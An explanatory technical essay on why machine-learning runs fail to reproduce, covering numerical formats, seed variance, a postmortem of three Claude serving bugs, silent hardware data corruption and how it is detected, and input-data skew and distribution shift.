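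Changing a model's numerical format can change its results, even if the new format is more precise. *HindsightBench* (2026), an audit of whether models use knowledge of later events when making decisions about the past, ran the same weights in three formats, with 8-bit as the reference. On one of its main measures, the 4-bit format reproduced the reference result, but bfloat16, which is more precise than either, did not. An auditor who wants to repeat a result should therefore use the original format, even if a more precise one is available.

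Training also adds variation, because the seed sets the starting weights and the order of the data. For a model with 300 million weights, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, the last figure would be about 0.0105. These are rough estimates from five models in each group, but they fit earlier findings that a small disturbance can cause most of the variation. If so, a training run that differs from the original only in its rounding may end up about as far from it as a run with a new seed.

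Runs with only small differences in loss can also produce models that differ more in what they can do. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes large differences in benchmark accuracy between models of 1.3 billion weights trained with eight seeds, even when the data order was fixed. For a model of 3 billion weights, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found that scores on a grammar test varied by 1.6 points across three seeds. The apparent benefit of the training method under study ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a researcher who used only one seed could have reported either an improvement or a decline. Larger effects on other tests kept the same direction across seeds.

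### Whether the choice of chip affects some groups more

Nelaturu, Ravichandran and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fairness Impacts of Hardware Selection in Machine Learning*, trained image classifiers on four types of GPU, keeping the seeds, data order and software versions the same. For each group of images, they measured how much the loss changed when the GPU changed. On a set of face photographs labelled by ethnicity, the largest change was 0.034 for the biggest group, "White", and 0.122 for the smallest, "Others". Removing 80% of the ships from a set of everyday images also raised the largest change for ships from 0.017 to 0.046.

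Their explanation starts from an upper limit on the change in a group's loss:

change ≤ ‖g‖ · ρ + ½ · λ · ρ² + smaller terms

Here ρ is the largest distance between the weights from one GPU and those from another, g is the group's gradient at the end of training, and λ measures how sharply the group's loss curves. Training stops improving when the gradients of all the groups, weighted by size, cancel out. If there are two groups and one is a fifth the size of the other, the smaller group's gradient must be five times as long, so its loss tends to change more when the weights shift.

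These are differences in loss, and the differences in accuracy were modest. On two of the datasets, the researchers' accuracy-based measure of unfairness was about two percentage points, and adding a term to the training objective brought it below one. The models were small image classifiers, so the results are weak evidence about large language models. The inequality also holds for any two sets of weights, including two from the same GPU with different seeds. The experiments may therefore show that small groups are sensitive to any disturbance in training, including a change of chip. Either way, a developer who reports accuracy by group from a single training run could be misled.

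### What to log for an exact repeat

Cankaya repeated inference on NVIDIA chips with ordinary software and got identical bits as long as certain conditions stayed the same. An exact repeat requires a record of those conditions, as well as the input and the sampling settings, which Cankaya does not list.

| What to record | Why a repeat needs it |
|---|---|
| Input tokens | The same text can correspond to different tokens |
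| Sampling settings and each request's random state | They determine which token the software picks |
| Exact weights, in the format used | Converting them to another format changes the numbers |
| Chip model | Different models group and round additions differently |
| How the chips shared the work | Splitting a sum between chips changes its order |
| Versions of all software, with any custom kernels | An update can bring in different kernels |
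| Batch size at every step | It affects which kernels the software chooses |
| Which tokens the server processed together or took from a cache | This changes how it groups the additions |

Most of these stay the same for days or weeks. The batch size changes constantly, but it is only one whole number per step, so it takes almost no space to store, and it isn't needed to repeat a run if the kernels are batch-invariant. The record needs to identify the individual card only if someone is looking for a defective chip, since healthy cards of the same model give the same result.

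Even a complete record isn't enough to reproduce a run exactly if the software uses atomic adds, because the order of addition depends on timing that no log records. Cankaya found atomic adds in one routine for models compressed to whole-number weights. They are more common in training, where some standard routines use them to compute gradients. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, has a setting that replaces such operations with repeatable versions where they exist and otherwise stops with an error. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) stresses that this setting and the seed deal with different problems, since a seed fixes the random choices but doesn't affect rounding.

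To repeat a stretch of training, an engineer also needs the checkpoint, the exact batches in order, the random state, and the order in which the chips combined their gradients. Using the same type of chip makes this easier but may not be necessary. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces every rounding step of several NVIDIA chips. For one part of a small model, the program matched all 71 million intermediate values that Cankaya compared.

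### The smallest fault that a comparison can detect

If a run is exactly repeatable, one wrong token shows that something is wrong with the machine, the software or the log. Otherwise, anyone comparing two runs has to allow for harmless differences and will miss any fault smaller than those differences.

Suppose that an engineer checks a server by comparing its success rate on n tasks with an earlier rate on n other tasks. If the true rate is p both times, chance alone gives the difference a standard error of

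√(2p(1 − p)/n)

With 1,000 tasks on each side of the comparison and a success rate of 90%, the standard error of the difference is 1.3 percentage points. An engineer using the usual rule of two standard errors would attribute any drop of less than about 2.7 points to chance.

Suppose a fault ruins 0.8% of all requests. It lowers the success rate by only 0.72 percentage points, and the engineer would need about 14,000 tasks on each side of the comparison to detect the drop. If the fault ruined 16% of requests, a few dozen tasks on each side would be enough. But if a log recorded which server handled each request, the engineer could examine the suspect servers separately, and even the rarer fault would be obvious.

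Real evaluations are often much noisier than this. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on small mathematics tests, changing only the seed used to sample answers. Scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. Comparing trained models is even harder. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) calculated a margin of ±3.4 points from the size of its 1,000-question test, but found that repeating the training with new seeds changed the score by about twice that. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) also found large variation after fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). No seed reliably did better than the others, including the commonly used 42.

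### Three bugs in Claude's servers

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes in unusual detail three faults in Anthropic's serving system that made some answers from its Claude models worse in August and early September 2025. None of the faults was in the model weights. The company ran Claude on three kinds of chip (NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium) and sold it directly and through Amazon and Google. Users began to complain in early August, but their complaints at first looked like the usual variation in feedback, and the company opened an investigation only late that month.

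The first bug, which began on 5 August, sent some short Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for inputs of up to a million tokens. It affected about 0.8% of the model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how the company spread its traffic made the problem much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a string of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

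With a log of each request's length and the group of servers that handled it, a search for short requests on long-input servers would have found every case of this bug. Anthropic had not been running quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, and afterwards promised to do so to catch such errors. But even on the live system, an ordinary benchmark could easily have missed a fault that affected 0.8% of requests, especially since many of the answers to misrouted requests were probably usable.

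The second bug came from a wrong configuration that engineers installed on TPU servers on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and a user who asked for code might find an obvious syntax error in it. The bug affected three models, for between four days and just over a week, until engineers removed the configuration on 2 September.

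The useful log fields here are the output tokens with their probabilities, the type of chip and the version of the server's configuration. An engineer who sorted the strange tokens by configuration would have seen that they came from TPU servers and started on 25 August. Anthropic explains that the evaluations missed them partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A benchmark that marks only the final answer gives full credit to a correct solution with one stray word. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its pre-deployment checks.

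The third bug was in a compiler, and its history goes back to December 2024. Before picking a token at random, the software makes a shortlist of the most likely ones. The model computed its probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler for Google's TPUs converted some of the operations to 32 bits to save time. Different parts of the calculation then sometimes gave different results for which token was the most likely, and that token could drop off the shortlist. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote this part of the program and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes gave completely wrong results for certain batch sizes.

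The most direct evidence would be a log of the shortlist alongside the full set of probabilities, since the most likely token should always be on the shortlist. Logging the batch size and compiler version would help show when that token went missing. But adding these entries might have changed the bug's behaviour. According to Anthropic, the bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, which looks like ordinary noise in a benchmark score. By Creel's classification, this is a run-level fault because it arose when the compiler translated the program into machine code.

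Privacy rules slowed the investigation, though Anthropic doesn't say how much they affected the work on each bug. The company limits when its engineers may look at conversations, particularly those that users haven't sent in as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't see the answers that people were complaining about. The three bugs would have required different levels of access. Request lengths and server names reveal very little about what someone wrote, so engineers could have used them to find the misrouting without reading any conversations. An automatic count might have been enough to find the stray characters. The compiler bug was harder because engineers could reproduce it only with a prompt that triggered it under the right conditions.

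Readers have to take some of the account on trust. Anthropic states that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and it publishes percentages but not the logs behind them. It confirmed the compiler bug in one model, Claude Haiku 3.5, and suspected it in two others. Its engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there as a precaution.

### The same weights on different hosts

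Any company can offer an open-weight model as a service, and each chooses its own chips, software and number format. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts of the same model charge similar prices but differ considerably in speed and maximum input length. Customers can easily measure a host's speed, but it is harder for them to tell whether its answers are worse.

*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) tested 19 services that offered gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Overall quality scores ranged from 73.8 to 78.6 out of 100. The six services that used an 8-bit format scored on average 5.5 points lower on a set of 500 mathematics problems and 9 points lower on the 2025 AIME competition. The result on the 500 problems is more convincing, because the AIME has only 30 questions and 9 points is fewer than three of them. The paper also reports the AIME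 gap inconsistently, as 9.5 points in its table (scores from 41.5 to 51.0) and 12.5 elsewhere in the text.

Sampling settings, as well as the number format, can change a model's results. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, investigated reports of odd benchmark scores and traced many of them to wrong sampling settings. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes how the company then compared its own service with those of other hosts and found widespread differences. It then published a set of tests for hosts. One test uses very long outputs, because short tests can miss caching faults and damage from low-precision formats. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot gives no figures for individual hosts, and because it sells access to the same models, it has an interest in showing that its rivals run them badly.

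However, an engineer's attempt to match Moonshot's service supports the general point. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that Moonshot's own service made 1,286 tool calls (structured instructions to other software) in a test of 4,000 requests, all in the correct format. The engineer then ran the published weights on vLLM, a popular open-source inference engine, and described the first results as "broken".

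A host could settle many such questions by publishing the number format, software versions and default sampling settings with each response. Without this information, a customer can test statistically whether outputs differ, but may not learn why. Even a government can have this problem, as the French state does with *compar:IA* (2026), its website where people compare language models. The site's operators tried to avoid heavily compressed versions, but they warn that some hosts may serve lower-precision models without saying so, and that the operators can't always see or control which version answers.

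## Hardware that computes wrongly without warning

A defective chip may give a different result even when the software is exactly repeatable, and the log often contains no sign of the error.

Some hardware faults stop the machine and end the job immediately. Others raise an error signal, for instance when a memory check fails, and the software halts before the bad value can spread. In silent data corruption, the hardware gives no signal, so the program keeps using the wrong result.

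A silent error can still cause a crash later, at a point that misleads investigators. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two confusing cases at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In one, a GPU made an error while the software was counting how many tokens to send to each expert of a mixture-of-experts model. The program stopped several lines later because two arrays had different sizes, although the code at that line was correct. In the other, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint. The loss jumped in at least six of them, but not always at the same step, whereas an ordinary bug would probably have made it jump at the same step each time. Engineers at the company often spent days or weeks looking for a software fault before they considered the hardware.

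### What makes a chip miscalculate

Some chips leave the factory with a defect that the tests missed. Others have a weak part that fails early in use, or wear out. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-PRISM* that many such defects slow a circuit down without stopping it from working. A chip's clock gives each circuit a fixed time to finish, and a slightly slow circuit may meet the deadline at one voltage and temperature but miss it at another. When it misses, the chip passes on whatever value is there. The same chip can therefore get a calculation right when lightly loaded and wrong when busy.

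Wear seems to be a large part of the problem. Of the confirmed cases that Zheng and colleagues tracked, engineers found only 25% before the GPUs went into service. Another 25% appeared within two months, another 10% within six months, and 40% after about a year. Restarting a machine can hide a fault for a while. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also studied ByteDance's GPUs in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*. They restarted a GPU with a known memory fault, and it passed every test, but the fault returned a month later.

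Radiation can cause errors in a chip without a defect. A cosmic ray flips a bit, as in Creel's example of the balloon-borne telescopes, and the chip then works normally. Radiation doesn't seem to be the main cause of errors in data centres. Lei and colleagues detected 18 incidents and could reproduce all of them on the GPUs where they had occurred, which suggests lasting defects.

### What error-correcting memory misses

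Data-centre GPUs protect their memory with error-correcting codes (ECC). When the hardware writes a value, it also stores a few extra bits calculated from that value. When it reads the value back, it checks that the value still matches those bits. The usual codes can repair one flipped bit and detect two, but they may miss three or more (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026, *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*).

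ECC would have corrected the flipped sign in the spam filter if the bit flipped in protected memory. But if the chip's adder returns −2.5 when the correct sum is 1.5, the hardware calculates the extra bits from −2.5 and stores them with it. ECC then finds no error when the value is read, because it checks only that the value read matches the value written.

The other readings that logs usually contain don't help either. Zheng and colleagues compared defective GPUs with healthy ones and found no difference in their clock speeds, temperatures or status registers, and no link between ECC error counts and silent errors. ECC can also miss errors it is designed to catch. In one case that Lei and colleagues investigated, a single bit flipped in a stored value and ECC did not react.

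### One flipped bit in bfloat16

The harm from a flipped bit depends on which bit it is. The bfloat16 format stores a number in 16 bits: one for the sign (s), eight for an exponent (e) and seven for a fraction (f). For ordinary numbers,

value = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f/128)

The number 0.5 has s = 0, e = 126 (01111110 in binary) and f = 0. Flipping the first bit of e changes it to 254, and the value becomes 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the last bit of f changes it to 1, and the value becomes 0.5 × (1 + 1/128), or about 0.504.

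| Bit flipped in 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Second exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.504 |

The same flip of the top exponent bit turns 2 into 0, 1 into infinity, and 1.5 into NaN ("not a number", a marker for an invalid result). Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so a single one can spread through a whole cluster and halt training, which is expensive but gets noticed.

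Altenbernd and colleagues trained a model with 60 million weights and flipped single bits in the inputs to the GPU's matrix multiplications in one of every ten steps, for 1,000 steps. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on the final loss. Flips in the top three exponent bits produced NaNs, while flips in two middle exponent bits raised the loss without producing any. The middle bits are more worrying for anyone who relies on the log, because the damaged values still look like valid numbers.

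### How many faulty chips a large run should expect

In 2025 Meta put the rate of silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices. The corresponding rate for bit flips of the kind that cosmic rays cause had been about one per million. A run on 16,384 chips, like that of Llama 3 405B, would then have on average

16,384 × 1/1,000 ≈ 16 faulty chips

If the faults are independent, the number of faulty chips would usually be between 8 and 24, and the chance of having none would be 0.999^16,384, or about one in 13 million.

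Yet Meta attributed only six interruptions in 54 days of the Llama 3 run to silent data corruption, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini, which would be four to eight over the same period. These are counts of events, while Meta's rate is a count of faulty devices. Meta did not state the period that rate covers or how many of the faulty devices its tests would remove before a run. A faulty chip adds to the count of interruptions only if the job triggers the defect, the damage stops the job, and somebody traces it to the chip.

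Lei and colleagues checked the arithmetic of ByteDance's training jobs continuously over 35 million GPU-hours. They found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, only three of which had shown up as training failures. The Llama 3 run took about 21 million GPU-hours, so at ByteDance's rates it would have had about eight faulty GPUs and eleven incidents, with two of the incidents showing up as training failures. These are small numbers from different hardware, but they suggest that the one-in-a-thousand rate is about right and that most silent errors go uncounted.

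The Llama 3 run stopped 466 times in 54 days, or about once every 2.78 hours. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) cites Meta for a hardware failure at that interval, and Zheng and colleagues repeat the claim, but the 466 stops include some that were not hardware failures.

### Training on defective nodes

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) examines how real defects affect training, using 15 nodes that had failed a cloud company's tests for silent errors. Some of these nodes had been healthy when they entered service. The researchers paired each of the 15 with a healthy node, which trained the same model on the same data at the same time. A compiler fixed the order of all operations, and the healthy nodes produced identical results to the last bit. Any difference within a pair therefore came from the defect and not from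 harmless rounding.

An early error affects everything after it, which makes later errors hard to count. In the first experiment, the researchers therefore compared the two nodes' results after every attention and feed-forward calculation (the two main parts of each layer) and replaced the defective node's values with the correct ones before continuing. Twelve of the 15 nodes made errors. On the worst node, nearly 3% of the values from the forward attention calculation were wrong. The least affected of the twelve had errors in only one of the four types of calculation, in fewer than one value in 100 trillion. The errors tended to come in bursts, and some wrong values were off by a factor of more than 100.

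The next experiment let errors build up within a training step, and corrected the weights only at the end of it. The measure of damage was

‖g′ − g‖ / ‖g‖

where g is the gradient from the healthy node and g′ the gradient from the defective one. The largest value on any node at any step was 5.1%, and on 12 of the 15 nodes it never exceeded 2%. An error of 5.1% can change the logged gradient norm by at most 5.1%, which would be hard to tell from its normal fluctuation.

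Finally, Ma and colleagues let each pair of nodes train a model the size of Llama 3 8B for 2,500 steps without correction. The loss was nearly identical on all the nodes, but the weights on the defective nodes drifted steadily away from those of their partners. One node matched its partner exactly for 450 steps and then began to drift quickly. Most nodes drifted at similar speeds even though their error rates differed enormously. Ma and colleagues conclude that a hardware error mainly triggers a divergence that training then enlarges. This fits the finding that a tiny disturbance can account for most of the variation between seeds.

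Different weights don't necessarily make a model less accurate. The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on six sets of multiple-choice questions. In most cases, the models trained on defective nodes were about as accurate as the one trained on the healthy node, and their answers differed from its answers no more than if the training data had come in another order. But one defective node's model got every question wrong on CosmosQA, a reading test on which the healthy node's model scored 90.8% and Mistral-7B had scored 56.3% before any fine-tuning. The loss had spiked near the end of training, too late to recover. On OpenbookQA, another of the tests, the same node's model scored 84.7%, slightly better than the healthy node's 83.8%, so checking the node with that task alone would not have revealed the defect.

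In these experiments, the whole model ran on one defective node. A large run averages gradients from many nodes, which should dilute the damage. On the other hand, 2,500 steps is a small fraction of a real training run.

### Measurements that make the errors rarer

Ma and colleagues' most detailed measurements may have affected the error rate they were measuring. When they compared values after every calculation, Node 14 made errors only rarely over more than 4,000 steps. When they compared values once per step, its gradients were wrong at every step. They think the constant copying left the chips waiting, and that less busy chips make fewer errors. The two experiments also used different model depths and batch sizes, so the comparison doesn't isolate this effect. If the explanation is right, the error frequencies from the first experiment are too low.

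Zheng and colleagues saw the same effect in a simpler test, repeating one matrix multiplication on defective GPUs with and without heavy monitoring code. On two of the GPUs, the monitoring lowered the error rate but also produced NaNs that had not occurred without it. The compiler bug in Anthropic's servers had likewise appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were enabled. A very detailed log may therefore show fewer errors than the run would have had without the logging.

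Whether a test run reveals a defect also depends on how heavily it loads the chip. Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025), in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, trained models of several sizes on 12 defective nodes. One node made no errors with their standard model but produced NaNs with a model whose layers were almost three times as wide. Skipping the steps with NaNs didn't save that run, because the gradients were already growing out of control.

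They also found that the harm from a defective node depends on the learning rate. With a low learning rate, no defective node ended with a loss more than 0.17% above the healthy one's. With a rate ten times as high, five of the 12 ended significantly worse, and one of those runs failed altogether. The healthy node reached its lowest loss at the higher rate, so an engineer tuning the settings on good hardware would have had a reason to choose it.

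### Faults that researchers put in on purpose

Several studies in 2026 used simulated faults to find out which errors do the most harm. Simulation lets researchers choose where an error occurs, which they can't do with a defective chip.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked closely at attention, which calculates three sets of numbers for each token, called the query, key and value. It compares queries with keys to determine how much each token should count, then mixes the values in those proportions. They trained two models, with 124 million and 135 million weights. In 1% of the steps, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 numbers from one chosen part of the model, and they recorded the highest jump in the loss and the increase that remained at the end.

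Faults in the queries and keys barely moved the loss at first, but did the most lasting damage of any faults in the forward calculation. Faults in the values caused larger jumps in the loss, which later training mostly undid. Attention turns its comparisons into proportions that add up to 1, so a huge error in a query can't produce a huge output. It can only give weight to the wrong tokens, and the next updates then build on that mistake. Ranking faults by the size of the loss spike would therefore put them in nearly the reverse order of their lasting damage. The pattern held when faults were ten times rarer and when they occurred in a different layer. However, the runs continued for fewer than 1,000 steps after the faults began, so the damage was only shown to last for a short time by the standards of real training.

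Tyagi and colleagues simulated parts of NVIDIA's H100 GPU with one point in the circuit stuck at 0 or 1, and collected more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then reproduced the patterns that the chip's own protections don't catch in 7,664 complete training runs of small GPT-2 models, with one faulty GPU among 16. Depending on the model and number format, 57–76% of the runs ended with a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) within 1% of a fault-free run's.

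Some of the other runs crashed, and in some the loss jumped and kept rising. Others never produced a NaN but settled at a worse loss. In others, the loss looked normal throughout while the weights drifted away from those of a healthy run. Models from these last runs still did worse than healthy ones on two language tests.

The number format made a large difference. For the smaller model, 42% of runs in an 8-bit format crashed, compared with 27% in bfloat16 and 17% in FP16, the other common 16-bit format. But only 0.5% of the 8-bit runs finished with a noticeably different perplexity, compared with 11% in FP16. Crashes waste time but appear in the log, so the 8-bit format may be safer for someone who must decide whether to trust a finished model. Tyagi and colleagues attribute the extra crashes to the narrower range of numbers in lower-precision formats. That can't explain why bfloat16 crashed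 more often than FP16, because bfloat16 has a far wider range.

The studies disagree about which stage of training is most vulnerable. Altenbernd and colleagues found that faults raised the final loss almost only when they occurred in the backward pass, which calculates the gradients. Tyagi and colleagues found that faults in the forward pass were among the most harmful, while faults in the gradients of the weights did little, partly because averaging over 16 GPUs diluted them. Altenbernd and colleagues used one GPU, so there was no such averaging, and measured the result after only 1,000 steps. The ranking probably depends on such choices, so it would be premature to protect only one stage.

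### Real defects and simulated ones as evidence

Defective chips show what errors look like better than the random flips in TrainSDC do. Lei and colleagues repeated a multiplication about 920,000 times on a faulty GPU. The correct answer was −8.58 × 10^20, and they saw only three kinds of wrong answer: a number close to zero, a large number with the wrong sign, and infinity. On another GPU, the errors formed a regular grid in the output, mostly in groups of four, and the researchers traced them to a single execution unit. Zheng and colleagues had a GPU that failed only when its inputs fell within certain ranges. The random flips lack these patterns. They also represent transient errors, whereas the errors at ByteDance recurred on the same chips.

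Defective chips are scarce, and researchers can study only those that someone has already detected. Ma and colleagues had 15 nodes to study, and Zheng and colleagues had 23 GPUs. A defect that no current test can detect would be missing from both samples.

Simulations allow thousands of controlled runs, but their results depend on assumptions about how often faults occur. Altenbernd and colleagues acknowledge that their fault rates are higher than those in real training and call their experiments stress tests. *LLM-PRISM* is a useful compromise because its error patterns come from a real chip design, though Tyagi and colleagues still had to assume how often each fault would take effect, and their largest model had 355 million weights. Simulations are therefore better evidence of which errors do more harm than of how often errors harm training. A normal loss curve is weak evidence that the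 hardware was sound, and this is the most reliable finding because both kinds of study support it.

### Testing the fleet

The simplest way to look for defective chips is to give every machine calculations with known answers. Meta's Fleetscanner does this while servers are out of service for maintenance, and covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. The snapshot of the Llama 3 run covered 54 days, so a chip that became defective just after one test could have corrupted nearly all of it before the next test. Meta also uses Ripple, which runs tests lasting from milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work and covers the fleet in days.

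No test can try every input, and many defects appear only with particular ones. Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's diagnostic tests, which take hours, on eight machines with known silent errors, and the tests caught two of them. An earlier ByteDance figure for the detection rate was about 70%. Lei and colleagues attribute the gap to strict screening, which all eight machines had already passed and which had removed machines with easily detected defects.

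Engineers can also watch for symptoms. Monitoring the loss and gradient norm adds almost no overhead, but it revealed only 25% of the defective GPUs in a comparison by Zheng and colleagues. Meta's Hardware Sentinel flags suspicious patterns of software errors, and Meta reports that it outperforms testing-based methods by 41%. In ByteDance's comparison, it found only 17.5% of the defective GPUs, fewer than the hardware tests did. Meta's figure comes from a varied fleet running many kinds of work, and the method seems to transfer poorly to GPUs used for training, where a defect may cause no software error.

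### Checksums

A checksum tests a calculation while the job is running. The main operation in a language model is multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, to get a third, C. Adding up each row of C should give the same totals as adding up each row of B first and then multiplying A by those sums:

(A · B) · 1 = A · (B · 1)

where 1 stands for a column of ones. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), with totals of 41 and 93. The shortcut takes the row sums of B, 11 and 15, and gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a faulty chip calculates 26 instead of 22, the first row of C adds up to 45, and the check fails.

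The shortcut takes far less work than the full multiplication, but rounding makes the two totals differ slightly, so the software has to tolerate small gaps. Ma and colleagues tried checksums in a 32-bit format on their defective nodes, and the method flagged errors frequently on only one of them. With bfloat16 outputs, the rounding is coarse enough to hide even fairly large errors. Lei and colleagues got around this by computing the totals from the 32-bit intermediate results that GPUs keep inside the chip, before the chip rounds those results to bfloat16. In their tests with injected faults, checksums from the rounded outputs needed errors about 10,000 times as large to work equally well.

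Checksums work only for operations with a suitable algebraic rule. Lei and colleagues found such a rule for attention, but other operations, such as the normalisation steps that keep values in a workable range, need a different check.

### Doing the calculation twice

Repeating a calculation can expose an error in any operation if the software is deterministic. Repeating every calculation would roughly double the amount of computation in a run, so engineers look for calculations that the software already repeats. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and calculates them again later. ByteDance's system compares short fingerprints of the two versions. The comparison caught 12 of the 18 incidents, including the memory fault that ECC had missed. Together with checksums on a sample of the multiplications, it slowed training by 0.86%. Engineers later found one more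 faulty GPU, whose error was in a part of the model that the system didn't cover.

*TrainSDC* proposes repeating only the query and key calculations and using checks that need less computation elsewhere, which slowed two small models by 1.65% and 6.76%. The check on the rest of the forward pass is much weaker. With ten corrupted numbers per fault, it detected 35% of the test faults in one model and 15% in the other.

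Both systems repeat the work on the same chip, so a chip that makes the same mistake each time would pass. Only an independent check, such as a checksum or another chip, could expose the mistake. Lei and colleagues report that all the errors they saw were erratic, but this kind of comparison finds erratic errors more easily than consistent ones.

Using a second machine closes that gap. Ma and colleagues suggest a shadow node, or group of nodes, that repeats the work of a different part of the cluster at each step and compares the gradients. In a run with 128 groups of nodes, each processing its own share of the batch, one extra group would add less than 1% to the hardware and could check each of the others once every 128 steps. That would soon expose a node that errs all the time. But if a node errs in only one step in 1,000, the shadow group would take 128,000 steps on average to catch an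 error. Meta describes a similar scheme with several pools of shadow nodes, and warns that it requires large changes to the training software and moves much more data.

ByteDance also uses a method with less overhead when something already looks wrong. Its SDCHunter system splits the cluster into two halves, gives both the same data from a recent checkpoint, and compares fingerprints of what passes between the main stages of the model. Zheng and colleagues report that it has found 40 defective GPUs, usually needs fewer than 100 steps to narrow down the search, and lets training resume within an hour. Comparing fingerprints after every operation would have made the job take nearly eight times as long. Deterministic training, which the method requires, changed the time per step by less than 0.01%.

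SDCHunter starts only when somebody notices a symptom, and 15 of the 18 incidents in the other ByteDance study had no symptoms. Rare errors also take a lot of computing to reproduce. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a chip's defect appears in only 0.01% of attempts, finding that chip by ordinary replay would take almost three times as much computing as the training run. When two machines disagree, comparing them doesn't show which is wrong, so ByteDance adds a third.

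## Problems in input data that appear only in the run

Correct code on a working chip will still give bad results if the input data are bad. Creel's example is the risk scores that some American courts use in bail and sentencing decisions to predict whether a defendant will offend again. The scores often rely on the number of earlier arrests, and police are more likely to arrest members of some racial groups for the same conduct. Creel calls this a "classic garbage-in, garbage-out data problem" that nobody could find by inspecting the algorithm or the code. Finding it requires knowing how people collected the data, how the data are distributed and how the software uses them.

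### Skewed datasets and faulty runs

Suppose 20% of residents in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence each year. The police arrest a quarter of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and half in the second, so the arrest rates are 5% and 10%. A model that learns from the arrest records will assign people in the second neighbourhood a risk about twice as high. Changing the seed or the chip will not remove this difference, and neither will logging the run more carefully.

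Creel classifies this example under run transparency, whose definition includes the input data. But a statistician could find the skew without training a model, by comparing the arrest records with a survey of offending. The run log would be little help, because it contains the arrests but not the offences that the police missed. The skew is in the dataset, so it is present in every run that uses that dataset. Creel's three forms of transparency don't include a separate category for facts about datasets, which may be why the example was placed under run transparency.

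Some of what a defendant would want to know concerns the run, such as which version of the dataset the developer used and what the software read about the defendant. If the court's system merged the files of two men with the same name, one of them would get a score based partly on the other's arrests, and studying the training data would not reveal the error. More generally, people need a run record to find out which data a program read, in what order and after what processing, and which inputs it received once in use.

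### Live inputs that differ from the training data

Engineers call a difference between the training data and the data a model later receives distribution shift. Write x for an input, such as a defendant's age and record, and y for the outcome that the model predicts. The probability of seeing the two together splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

where P(y|x) is the probability of an outcome given the input. In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. A court might start scoring younger defendants, although people of a given age and record re-offend as often as before. In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same, as when spam grows from 30% to 60% of all mail but reads as it always did. In concept shift, P(y|x) itself changes. If the police step up their patrols, they will re-arrest more people with the same age and record.

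Label shift, a change in how common each class is, can make a model less accurate even when the inputs within each class look the same as before. Suppose the word "prize" appears in 40% of spam and 5% of other mail. When 30% of mail is spam, 77% of the messages with "prize" are spam. When 60% of mail is spam, 92% are, so a filter that still uses the old probability underestimates the chance that such a message is spam. The input log gives some evidence of this shift, because the share of messages containing "prize" rises from 15.5% to 26%.

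A common measure of such changes, long used by banks to monitor credit scores, is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts the inputs into groups and compares each group's share of the training data, p, with its share of the live data, q:

PSI = Σ (q − p) · ln(q/p)

Suppose that 70% of the defendants in the training data were under 35 and 30% were older, while the live inputs divide evenly:

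(0.5 − 0.7) · ln(0.5/0.7) + (0.5 − 0.3) · ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.067 + 0.102 ≈ 0.17

Both terms are positive because a group's share and its logarithm always rise or fall together. As a rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, one from 0.1 to 0.25 is worth checking, and one above 0.25 means a large shift.

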